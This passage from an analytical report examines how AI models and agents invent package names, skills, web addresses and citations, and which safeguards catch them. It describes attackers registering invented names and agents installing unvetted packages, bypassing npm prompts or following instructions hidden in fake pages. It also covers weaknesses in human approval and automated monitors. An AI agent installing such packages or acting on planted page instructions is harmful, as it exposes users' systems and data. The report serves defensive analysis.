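Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads that day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. Downloads of unused names normally drop to zero after the first day, so he concludes that the later ones came from agents following the skills. In a later Aikido article, *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports that a couple of requests were still arriving each day.

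His explanation is plausible, but 12 downloads in five days is weak evidence for it. A download count doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran the command, and skills look enough like ordinary documentation that someone could have typed it by hand. The case does show that an invented name can receive real requests without an attacker promoting it.

Better evidence that agents install packages nobody has vetted came in August 2026. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed names in files that 120 web domains publish for AI agents to read. Agents then installed code inside corporate networks. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), one Fortune 500 company's agent contacted the researchers' server less than an hour after they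 registered a name. Some of the unclaimed names may have come from outdated documentation rather than a model's invention, but agents would respond the same way.

### Approval prompts

In principle, a person can still step in when an agent asks for permission. The npm command in those skills has its own prompt, which shows the missing package's name and asks whether to proceed. It doesn't show the publisher or registration date, so a person who has never heard of `react-codeshift` learns almost nothing from it.

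According to npm's documentation, the prompt is there because people mistype package names. But npm defaults to yes when it detects an automated build or when the command isn't connected to an interactive terminal. Agents often run commands this way. Eriksen writes that agents simply answer yes, but in many cases npm may not show them the prompt at all.

People don't do much better when asked to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. So Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or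 more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But people would probably catch even fewer invented package names, because those usually look ordinary and the swapped commands were meant to look dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. They might therefore pay more attention to a list of new packages in the plan than to a separate prompt for each one, though the study didn't test this.

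### Skills that nobody published

Developers also ask agents which skill to use, because the largest catalogue lists more than 1.7 million, too many to browse. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often agents name a skill that nobody has published.

The researchers sent 15,000 requests to 12 configurations: four models on their own and eight agents. A third of the requests were real questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The rest gave the description of a popular published skill and asked for its name. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in the skill registries or in a skill file on GitHub.

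On average, 36.0% of the names from the models and 36.9% of those from the agents didn't exist. The average was higher for the forum questions (43.1%) than for the descriptions (29.4%). Many forum questions have no matching skill, so the right answer is often to recommend nothing.

These percentages are of distinct names, not requests, so they are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter an invented skill. Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the requests and produced only 81 invented names in the whole test, but those were 34.6% of all the names it gave.

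The software around a model also affected the rate. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of 6.5%, the lowest in the study, but inside two agents its rate was 25.5% and 23.3%. The agents used a different search tool, which may partly explain the increase.

These rates are probably so much higher than those for packages because skills are new. Anthropic published the standard format in December 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, still invented 36.7% of its skill names without a search tool. But it can have seen only a few weeks of material about skills, so later models may do better.

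Eleven of the 12 configurations could search the web, and their instructions told them to check a name before recommending it, but this didn't solve the problem. Many of the invented names are ordinary phrases for a task, such as editing text, or the names of well-known programs. A web search for such a name returns plenty of pages about the task or program, but only a search of the skill registries could show whether anyone has published a skill under that name.

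Asking the model to judge the name failed too. Yuan and colleagues showed seven models a mixture of real and invented skill names and asked whether each one existed. The models answered "no" about 90% of the time, so they rejected about 91% of their own inventions but recognized only 10% of the real skills. These two figures average about 51%, and random guessing would score 50%.

Filters that look for misspellings don't help much either. The typical invented skill name is six single-character changes away from the nearest real one, and only 9.3% of invented skill names are close enough to look like a typing error. Churilov found that invented package names are often much closer to real ones.

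Registries could reserve the names that models invent most often. Yuan and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because 92.8% of the invented names came from a single configuration. However, their totals are inconsistent. They report 5,669 different invented names overall, but their counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338. For both totals to be right, the average name would have to come from more than three configurations. Reserving names might therefore work better than they expect.

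To test whether an invented name could lead to an installation, the researchers published a harmless skill under an invented name that Claude Code kept suggesting. In an isolated test environment, Claude Code recommended it again and installed it when they told it to. The test shows that the same agent can invent a name and later install the skill published under it without detecting a problem. It doesn't show an agent acting entirely alone, because a person gave the instruction to install.

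### Limiting agents to real skills

The most effective defence in the study used retrieval. For each request, the system found the ten published skills with the most similar descriptions and told the model to choose only from those. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with four open models and 2,000 requests, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

Even so, none of the four named the right skill more than 16.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that the defence "crippled the agent's usefulness".

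| Model | Invented names, before | Invented names, after | Right skill, before | Right skill, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |

The two weakest models became much more useful, while the two strongest became somewhat less useful. Across all four, the average share of correct answers rose from 10.3% to 13.6%, and the share of requests left unanswered fell slightly, from 73.9% to 68.0%. The models were bad at finding the right skill before the defence and mostly remained so after it.

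The other defences had clearer trade-offs. When the researchers asked the models to review their own answers and remove any name they couldn't verify, 33.2% of the remaining names still didn't exist, and the share of requests with no recommendation rose to 87.4%. Accepting a name only if two configurations produced it removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real skills.

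Retrieval seems clearly worth using for skills, since a wrong but real skill is usually less dangerous than an invented name that a stranger can claim. It isn't complete protection, though. If an attacker has already published a skill with a suitable description, the search may include it among the ten results.

### Invented web addresses

Agents also fetch web pages, and models invent addresses for those too. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this for 913 brands, including banks, shops and government services. The researchers sent 685,339 prompts to two models and collected 2.1 million different addresses.

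Security databases flagged 13,229 of these addresses, about 0.6%, as malicious. This figure counts individual pages, several of which can share a domain (a registered name such as example.com). The models may not have invented all of these addresses, because they could have repeated some from their training data.

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It classes 89.2% of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere as invented pages or subdomains on existing domains. That leaves around 87,600 addresses on unregistered domains, so there can be at most that many unregistered domains. Even that would be far too many for the brands to buy.

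Both models were small, low-cost versions released in the first half of 2025, and Unit 42 designed the prompts to get them to invent addresses, so the rates are weak evidence of what people get from a leading model in everyday use. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that block such addresses.

Unit 42 describes six domains that its models produced and somebody else registered, five of them 23 to 51 days after the model first produced the name. One of the five hosted a copy of a postal service's online marketplace, built to steal customers' payment details. The attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the copy, which Unit 42 takes as a sign that the domain also came from a model.

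A simpler explanation is that the names were easy for a fraudster to think of. Several were a brand followed by an ordinary word such as "login" or "business". In the sixth case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before the model produced it. As in Churilov's study of package names, there is no comparison group.

The study didn't test agents, but Unit 42 points out that they may act on a fake site before anyone has decided whether to trust it. A person who lands on a fake login page still has to type in a password before the attacker gets anything. An agent may follow instructions hidden in the page, or send confidential data to the address as part of its task.

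### Invented repositories

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues found the same problem with code repositories. Models gave nonexistent locations in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill. These are the worst cases, and the averages are lower. Different models often produced the same wrong location.

Their main recommendation for the makers of agents is to require a search before every download. A popular project has a page that gives its exact location, so a search can replace a wrong answer with a right one. A search for a generic phrase can't do that when no skill of that name exists, which would explain why web search barely helped in the skills study.

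They suggest that platforms register names that are likely to be invented, redirect them to the real project, and look for hidden instructions in what users upload. They also suggest that platforms could stop people from reusing the name of an existing repository. That would cause problems on a site like GitHub, where copies normally keep the original's name and unrelated projects often share a common word.

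### Whether software can check better than people

An agent that acts alone removes a human check, but that check was poor. Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese* on Fastcase and explained the result away. A program can look up every name, including those a person might skip because they were tired or assumed a colleague had already checked.

Anthropic's study supports this for commands in general. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers, and its success rate didn't fall in long sessions. People may also check less carefully as models invent less, while a program runs the same check each time. But Anthropic's check looks for destructive or irreversible actions and for actions outside the user's environment. Installing a package is routine, so the check could well miss an invented one, and Anthropic didn't report testing this.

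*PackMonitor* checks package names more directly. As the model writes a name a few letters at a time, it blocks any next piece that can't lead to a name on a saved list of registered packages. The model can't end the name until it exactly matches an entry on the list. These restrictions apply only inside install commands.

With five models, this cut invented package names to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. The design nearly guarantees the zero, but a model prevented from writing an invented name may instead write the name of a real package that does something else.

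A check is less reliable when the model controls what happens with the result. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems that search the web and cite links. Between 3% and 13% of the links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Two agents that run many searches and write long reports had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%.

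The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0%, depending on the model, to under 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

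It therefore seems safer to put the check in the software that carries out the action, where the model can't skip it. This strengthens the case for barriers in install tools, because an agent's command to install from npm has to go through npm even if the agent's developer forgot to add a check.

Checking names isn't enough, though. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that agents are much better at catching suspicious names than suspicious sources, and almost always accept an instruction to install from an untrusted registry. Durnas recommends treating installation without a person's confirmation as a privileged operation, allowed only for agents that need it. npm could also refuse to install an unfamiliar package when nobody is there to answer its prompt. Some automated builds depend on the current default and would fail until their owners listed the packages those builds need.

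## Whether looking an item up settles the matter

Signers, publishers and install tools all have to look items up, as do developers who train a model to invent fewer of them. A lookup can wrongly report that an item exists or that it doesn't. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from tests of reference checkers, which several groups ran in 2026.

### How a reference checker works

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, describe a simple checker that runs on a laptop, with no language model and no internet connection. It works in five steps:

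1. Extract: the program reads the PDF, finds the reference list and separates the entries, rejoining any that a line or page break has split.
2. Parse: a small neural network labels the parts of each entry as title, author, journal, date or one of 14 other fields.
3. Query: the program searches for the title in saved copies of three databases, which cover language technology, computer science and arXiv.
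4. Compare: it counts the single-character changes between the cited title and the closest one it finds, and accepts a similarity of 90% or more. A 60-character title can therefore be about six characters off.
5. Decide: if no database has a close enough title, the program highlights the reference for a person to check.

An error in any step can make a real reference look invented. If the program cuts a title in half during extraction, the comparison fails. It also fails for a history book, because none of the three databases covers history.

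This checker ignores author names because people abbreviate them in so many ways. It therefore accepts a reference with a real title and invented authors, which is a serious gap. Of the 30 hallucinated references that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed, 17 had a real title, and all 17 had at least some invented author names.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that relies mainly on authors and flagged 94 of 100 invented citations from NeurIPS 2025 papers. But the test included no real references, so a program that flagged every citation would have scored 100.

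Comparing authors also causes false alarms, because databases contain errors. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of the ACM, a large computing publisher. In 229 of them, the printed reference was fine and the ACM's digital copy of it was faulty. For example, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

*CiteAudit* uses language models for most of these steps. Its system first compares a reference with those it has already verified, then searches the web, and checks Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if the web search is inconclusive. If the reference's similarity score with a verified one exceeds 0.92, the system accepts it without searching. This saves time, but the system could also accept an invented reference that closely resembles a verified one.

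### When the indexes disagree

A checker that queries several indexes needs a rule for cases where only some of them have the item. *HALLMARK* compared three rules using the same lookups in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

| Rule for flagging a reference | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any index lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most of the indexes lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
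| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The first rule is nearly useless because many real papers are missing from at least one index. The last rule rarely leads to a false accusation, but it misses most false references because many of them have a real title but the wrong authors or venue.

The *HALLMARK* team's own tool, bibtex-updater, also looks for contradictions in the other fields. It caught 82.0% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. The team developed it alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound on how well it would do elsewhere.

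A failed query can also look like a missing paper. During the *HALLMARK* tests, another index, Semantic Scholar, rejected the team's access key. A checker that treats such an error as "no record found" would flag every reference it looked up there.

### Measured accuracy

The table gives results from three tests. "From memory" means that a language model judged the reference without looking anything up.

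| Checker | Tested by | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| CiteAudit's own system | *CiteAudit* | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero | *CiteAudit* | 72% | 47% |
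| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | *HALLMARK* | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | *HALLMARK* | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | *HALLMARK* | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | *HALLMARK* | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unresolved cases | *HALLMARK* | 99% | 4% |

The two best results come from teams testing their own systems. Badalova and Mayr tested other people's tools, and every checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Their test used only 33 problem references and 71 real ones from three documents. It may also have been unfair to HalRef, which expects papers in one conference's format.

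Checkers can do much better on clean data. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references taken from clean database records, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) taken from manuscripts and other public sources. The paper describes the two sets of results as strongly consistent. That is fair for its own system, which wrongly flagged 4% and 5% of real references, but not for GPT-5.2.

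Models working from memory also tend to wrongly flag real papers published after their training data ends. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. A model's accuracy can also change without notice, so a conference that tested its checker in spring can't assume the result still holds in autumn. *HALLMARK* ran the same test with the same prompt on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, and the share of real references the model wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15%.

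### What happened at ICLR

ICLR (2026) ran a checker on its submissions, using several databases and a web search. The organizers report a "significant false positive rate". For example, the checker flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English.

ICLR's area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewers, examined the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let the authors appeal.

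Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The organizers wouldn't say how many they rejected for this, but ICLR desk-rejected only 779 papers for violations of any kind. At least about a fifth of the flagged manuscripts therefore avoided desk rejection, though their authors may have withdrawn some first.

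These numbers are hard to reconcile with GPTZero's 47% in the table. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 300,000 of ICLR's citations. *CiteAudit* may have counted milder warnings as flags, or GPTZero may have set its tool differently for ICLR.

A checker can be right about nearly all references while most of its flags are wrong. Even if all 9,000 of GPTZero's flags had been wrong, it would have wrongly flagged only about 1.3% of ICLR's references. The organizers still had good reason to call the problem significant, because they had to deal with the flags.

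### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references and 0.27% of them are invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. Suppose also that its checker catches 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

- Of the 27 invented references, the checker flags about 24.
- Of the 9,973 real references, it flags about 100.
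- Only 24 of the 124 flags are right, or about one in five.

In general, if *p* is the share of references that are invented, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real references it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Real references far outnumber false ones, so *f* strongly affects how many flags are right. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of real references, about as good as the best results in the table, fewer than one flag in 20 is right. *HALLMARK* did a similar calculation for a collection in which 2% of references are false. Even there, only about one flag in six was right for the best checker that the team hadn't built.

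Flags are more reliable where invented references are more common. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.91% for SSRN, and at that rate nearly two in three of the example checker's flags would be correct. Some journals may see higher rates in submissions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She checks suspicious citations by hand before rejecting a paper.

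Automatically rejecting every paper with a flagged reference would be a bad idea even if only 1% of real references were wrongly flagged. A paper with 50 real references would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of at least one false flag, so a journal would turn away about two in five honest authors. In practice, false flags probably cluster in papers that cite translated titles, old books or regional journals. The journal would then wrongly reject fewer papers, but it would repeatedly reject work by the same kinds of author.

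Asking authors to check flagged references is much easier to defend, since a false alarm then takes them a few minutes to deal with. *Testing Our Foundations* recommends doing this before papers go out for review. A journal or conference that wants to reject papers should have a person confirm the flags first, as at ICLR. ACL also had human experts review every flagged citation before it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

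Human checkers can't always tell whether a reference is real. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* used an AI tool to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to cite a work that doesn't exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The remaining 13 were unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

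### Four ways a lookup misleads

False alarms mostly happen when a real item is missing from the index or the index has its details wrong. Other lookups mislead in the opposite direction and make a bad item look sound. Between them, there are four main ways to go wrong:

- A real item is missing from the index.
- Somebody has registered or indexed an invented item since the model named it.
- A different item has the same name or number.
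- The item is real but doesn't support the claim.

How much each of these matters depends on the kind of item.

| Kind of item | Real item missing | Invented item now listed | Different item, same name or number | Real item, wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | Possible for unpublished rulings | Rare, though it happened to *Varghese* | A real case at the cited volume and page | A major problem in recent filings |
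| Company policies | Likely for rules on internal pages | Possible if the company adopts the rule | An old version of the terms, or another country's | Air Canada's link to its own bereavement page |
| Packages | Private packages and import names | The main danger | A package with the same name in another registry | A package that does something else |
| Scholarly references | The main cause of false alarms | Citation-only entries | A real title or identifier with the wrong details | Probably the most common error |

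Finding a company's real policy page may not confirm what a chatbot said about the policy. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, so a customer who checked only that the airline had a bereavement policy would have missed the error.

References are a particular problem because an invented one can include details of a real paper. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, lists a citation with a real arXiv identifier that belongs to a different paper by different authors. Another citation gives the title of a real paper, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", and ten authors who didn't write it. A reader who looked up only the identifier in the first case, or only the title in the second, would find a real paper. To catch both errors, the reader has to check that the title, authors and identifier all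 belong to the same work.

*HALLMARK* tested a checker that asks only whether a reference's identifier works. It caught just 22% of the false references.

### When a package lookup becomes a trap

If a lawyer can't find a cited court decision, that is a warning, and finding it is at least somewhat reassuring. Finding a package, however, doesn't show that it is safe, because a package name can deliver malicious code only once someone has registered it, and registration is also what makes the lookup succeed.

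Suppose a model invents a package name. A developer looks it up, finds nothing and chooses another package. A stranger then registers the name. Later, a second developer gets the same suggestion, looks it up and finds a page with a description and a version number. The two developers were equally careful, but the check protected only the first. It may have made the second more confident about installing the package.

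An out-of-date list can therefore be safer than the live registry. A tool that accepts only names on a saved list, as *PackMonitor* does, would still refuse the stranger's package if the list was saved before Tuesday. But it would also refuse every legitimate package published after the list was saved.

How long a lookup result stays reliable depends on the item. *CiteAudit*'s system can reasonably store the result that a paper exists, because that won't change. But a developer's note that a package name is "nonexistent, so harmless" becomes wrong as soon as somebody registers the name.

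### How common misrepresented sources are

In science, citations of real sources that don't support the claim seem far more common than invented references. Jergas and Baethge estimated in a 2015 review that about a quarter of citations in medical journals had such errors. The rate for invented references in PubMed Central is 0.27%. If both rates applied to articles with 50 references, a typical article would have about 12 inaccurate citations, but only about one article in eight would have an invented reference.

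This comparison is rough because the quarter includes minor slips and comes from articles written long before chatbots. But even if only a tenth of those errors were serious, the serious ones would outnumber invented references by about nine to one. The problem also extends beyond medicine. *Testing Our Foundations* cites a 2021 study by Simon and colleagues, who found that computing researchers sometimes described the conclusions of the papers they cited inaccurately.

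The evidence from courts is mostly individual rulings. In both *Prososki* and *Fletcher*, the judges listed more misquoted or misdescribed sources than invented cases. Judges singled out these briefs because they were so bad, so the rulings don't show how common either error is in ordinary filings. But they are consistent with Chief Judge Elrod's observation that AI errors in filings now often involve misquoted or misdescribed sources. This may be because invented cases are easier to find, so lawyers who do some checking remove them and leave the other errors in.

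In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) suggest that people who mark student dissertations check that every reference exists and that its details match, then read the cited passage only for a sample, starting with the sources behind the dissertation's main claims. They tested the first two checks on 100 citations, ten of them invented. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. They don't report how many real references the models wrongly flagged, and they didn't test the reading step, which they think current tools handle unreliably.

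Existence checks could lead an author to replace an invented reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim. When a check flags the invented reference, the author can cite a real paper on the same subject without reading it. The new reference will pass every lookup, and a journal that counts only invented references will record an improvement.

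## Which safeguards carry over from one kind of item to another

A safeguard that works for one kind of item may be useless or even harmful for another. For example, a lookup can protect a lawyer who is checking a citation, but it can lead a developer who is checking a package name to an attacker's package. The table shows the most important differences.

| | Court decisions | Company policies | Packages | Scholarly references |
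|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | Courts, legal publishers and free case-law sites | The company itself | npm, PyPI and other registries | Several indexes, none complete |
| Can outsiders add to it? | No, although Westlaw and Lexis once loaded *Varghese* | No | Yes, within minutes | To some extent, through preprints and citation-only entries |
| Who relies on the item? | Lawyers and judges | Customers | Developers and agents | Authors, reviewers and readers |
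| Who suffers the harm? | Clients, opponents and courts | Customers, or the company if it has to pay | Developers and the users of their software | Readers, and researchers whose names appear on fake works |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Usually, because courts can strike briefs and cancel orders | Usually, with money | Often not, because stolen data stays stolen | Partly, because a correction doesn't reach every copy |
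| Can anyone make the item real? | No | Yes, the company | Yes, almost anyone | No |

Safeguards for packages have to work before installation, whereas courts and companies can put some mistakes right later.

### Acting only on items from a closed list

A closed list limits a person or program to the items on it. For example, a company may let its developers install only packages that a colleague has reviewed. The Linux systems Debian and Fedora apply the same idea to a whole operating system. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that new software reaches Debian and Fedora users only after it goes through the distribution's own process, which includes human review. A stranger can register an invented name on npm in minutes but can't add it to Fedora that way.

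A *lockfile* is a narrower closed list. It records the exact packages and versions a project already uses so that later installations fetch the same ones. It doesn't help with the first installation. If an agent installs an attacker's package, the install tool normally adds that package to the lockfile too.

The best evidence for closed lists comes from *PackMonitor*, which cut invented packages to zero by restricting a model to a saved list of names as it writes. Just showing a model some real package names does much less. In earlier results that *PackMonitor* cites, this lowered one small coding model's rate of invented packages only from 16.1% to 12.2%. *PackMonitor*'s zero result covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not the files in which many projects list their packages. The saved list was also a copy of PyPI's, so it would include any malicious package registered before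 the copy was made. The method can also use a company's own list of reviewed packages, which would protect better.

Closed lists are harder to use for court decisions, because legal research often means finding a case that isn't on anyone's list yet. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a legal assistant for Indian courts that checks citations against 51 stored cases. The assistant accepted eight real Supreme Court cases, all among the 51, and rejected two invented ones. It would presumably also have rejected a real case that wasn't stored.

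Much larger collections have gaps too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* checked American cases against CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database, and classed missing cases as unverifiable instead of fabricated. Across all subjects, 35.4% of the study's 40,840 citations were classed as unverifiable. A rule against citing anything a program can't confirm would have excluded all of them, including any that were real.

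Closed lists work better for company policies, since a company can give its support bot a complete set of published terms, though the bot can still misreport them. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested a chatbot that answered questions about companies' privacy policies and found problems in 60 of 368 answers (16.3%). Thirteen answers were incomplete because the software had captured only part of the policy. In 12 cases the model left out relevant information unless the user asked for it, and it sometimes invented details, such as facts about audits. Newer models would probably do better, but missing text would still be a problem.

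A stricter bot would quote the terms, and a program would compare each quotation with the published text. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, includes a check like this for statutes. A plain text search rejected legitimate quotations, because the model often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between them. The check therefore accepts a quotation if every fragment appears in the act. On a refund page, the same rule could let through a quotation that changes the terms. A bot might join "customers may claim a reduced fare" to "within 90 days" and skip "before they travel", and the check would accept the result because every fragment appears on the page.

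*PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model check a customer-service agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The second model goes through a checklist based on the company's policy, using only facts from the company's own systems, not the customer's claims. This could stop an agent from paying a refund that the policy doesn't allow. But if the agent has already promised the refund in the chat, blocking the payment puts the customer in the same position as Jake Moffatt.

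### Attaching the source itself

Another safeguard is to require anyone who cites an item to supply a copy. Judge Wingate's staff now supply a printout of every case they cite. The copy has to come from the record, though, since ChatGPT had written most of the copies that the lawyers filed in *Mata*. A link to a court's own website would have been much harder to fake.

It also helps to say which part of the source supports the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a court that warned it would disregard case citations without a *pinpoint*, the page that supports the lawyer's claim. A pinpoint saves the reader from searching the whole decision, but somebody still has to read the page. In the tests in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), language models accepted citations that gave the right case but the wrong page.

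For scholarly references, the equivalent is an identifier that links to the paper, though the reader still has to check that the title and authors match the page that opens. For company policies, a bot could show the relevant clause beside its answer. If Air Canada's bot had shown the rule against claims made after travel instead of only linking to it, the contradiction would have been much easier to notice.

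This safeguard works worst for packages, because attackers write the registry pages for their own packages. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, and considers download counts a poor signal because malicious packages get regular downloads too. Installation instructions from a well-known company are better evidence than the registry page, but they can also be wrong, as when Alibaba's instructions included installing Lanyado's test package.

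### Waiting before trusting a new entry

Many install tools can now refuse any package version that is less than a few days old. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when an update tool called Renovate added a delay because npm let publishers withdraw a new package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Waiting became mainly a security measure only in 2025 and 2026. According to *package managers need to cool down*, five JavaScript install tools added a delay within six months, including npm in February 2026, and the three main Python installers now have one too.

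The evidence comes mostly from attacks on popular packages. In September 2025 an attacker stole one npm maintainer's login and published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The community caught them in about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* found that most of the malicious releases in 21 well-known incidents were similarly short-lived. A separate review by William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default.

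A package with an invented name may survive much longer. Many people notice problems with `chalk`, but hardly anyone may be watching a new package that only chatbots recommend. Dependabot's delay applies only to updates of packages a project already uses, so it doesn't help when an agent adds a new one. The settings in npm and pip can cover new packages.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that people who wait get bug fixes and security patches later, and doubts that waiting stops many attacks. Dependabot avoids part of the first problem by skipping the delay for security updates. The objection about late patches is also much weaker for invented names, because nobody urgently needs a patch for a package they have never used. So it would make sense to wait longer before adding a new package to a project than before updating one it already uses.

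GitHub accepts that a delay does little against malicious code that stays dormant. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) uses other warning signs, such as a package that is less than 180 days old and lists no author. In 1,734 code samples, these signs led to ten extra flags, all for two real packages that a seven-day wait would have let through, since they were about two and five months old. But the test doesn't show that the method can stop an attack, because the researchers' own prompts had named both packages and nobody has shown that either is malicious.

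The same study found no invented imports in 1,134 samples written for ordinary programming tasks. Rules like these will therefore mostly interrupt developers who want a real package, which is a good reason for the rules to prompt a second check instead of blocking the installation.

Waiting is of limited use for the other kinds of item:

- **Court decisions:** Judge Neals withdrew his faulty opinion after 23 days and Judge Wingate replaced his order after three, so a lawyer who let new rulings settle for a month would have avoided both. But lawyers often need the newest ruling, and waiting doesn't expose a case that no court ever decided.
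- **Company policies:** A customer travelling to a funeral can't wait. A company could still have an employee confirm an unusual discount before its bot offers it.
- **Scholarly references:** Waiting can make things worse, because other authors may copy an invented reference in the meantime.

### Reserving the names that models invent

A registry can also block names that people are likely to install by mistake. In *Malicious packages on PyPI*, a 2017 mailing-list discussion, Nick Coghlan supported requiring approval for names that people often request but nobody has published. Richard Jones liked the idea but worried about the extra work for administrators. This safeguard also suits invented names well, since a name that several popular models recommend should cause frequent failed installations.

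PyPI's *Common questions* lists the main reasons a name may be unavailable: it matches a module that comes with Python, looks too much like an existing project, or is on the administrators' list of prohibited names. `requirements.txt` is prohibited because people often leave out part of the command for installing the packages listed in a file of that name. The incomplete command, like one that names an invented package, requests a package that nobody meant to publish.

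Durnas argues that rules against names similar to real ones miss most inventions, since about half of those in the 2024 study resembled nothing real. Names that several models share may be easier to block. In Churilov's data, 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions of names that all five models invented were of names one character away from a registered package. But a ban on exact names would miss variants. Raj and Sahu gave a model ten prompts that each asked for a particular invented package. The model proposed only one of those names unchanged, which their detector caught, and proposed shorter versions of three others.

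Some volunteers have tried to reserve names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer says he and a friend registered likely names beginning with `mcp-`, a common prefix for tools that connect language models to other software. The replies were mostly critical. One person said this broke PyPI's rules and that the pair should ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another objected that legitimate projects would need the volunteers' permission, and a third thought people who trust AI-written code should take responsibility for it.

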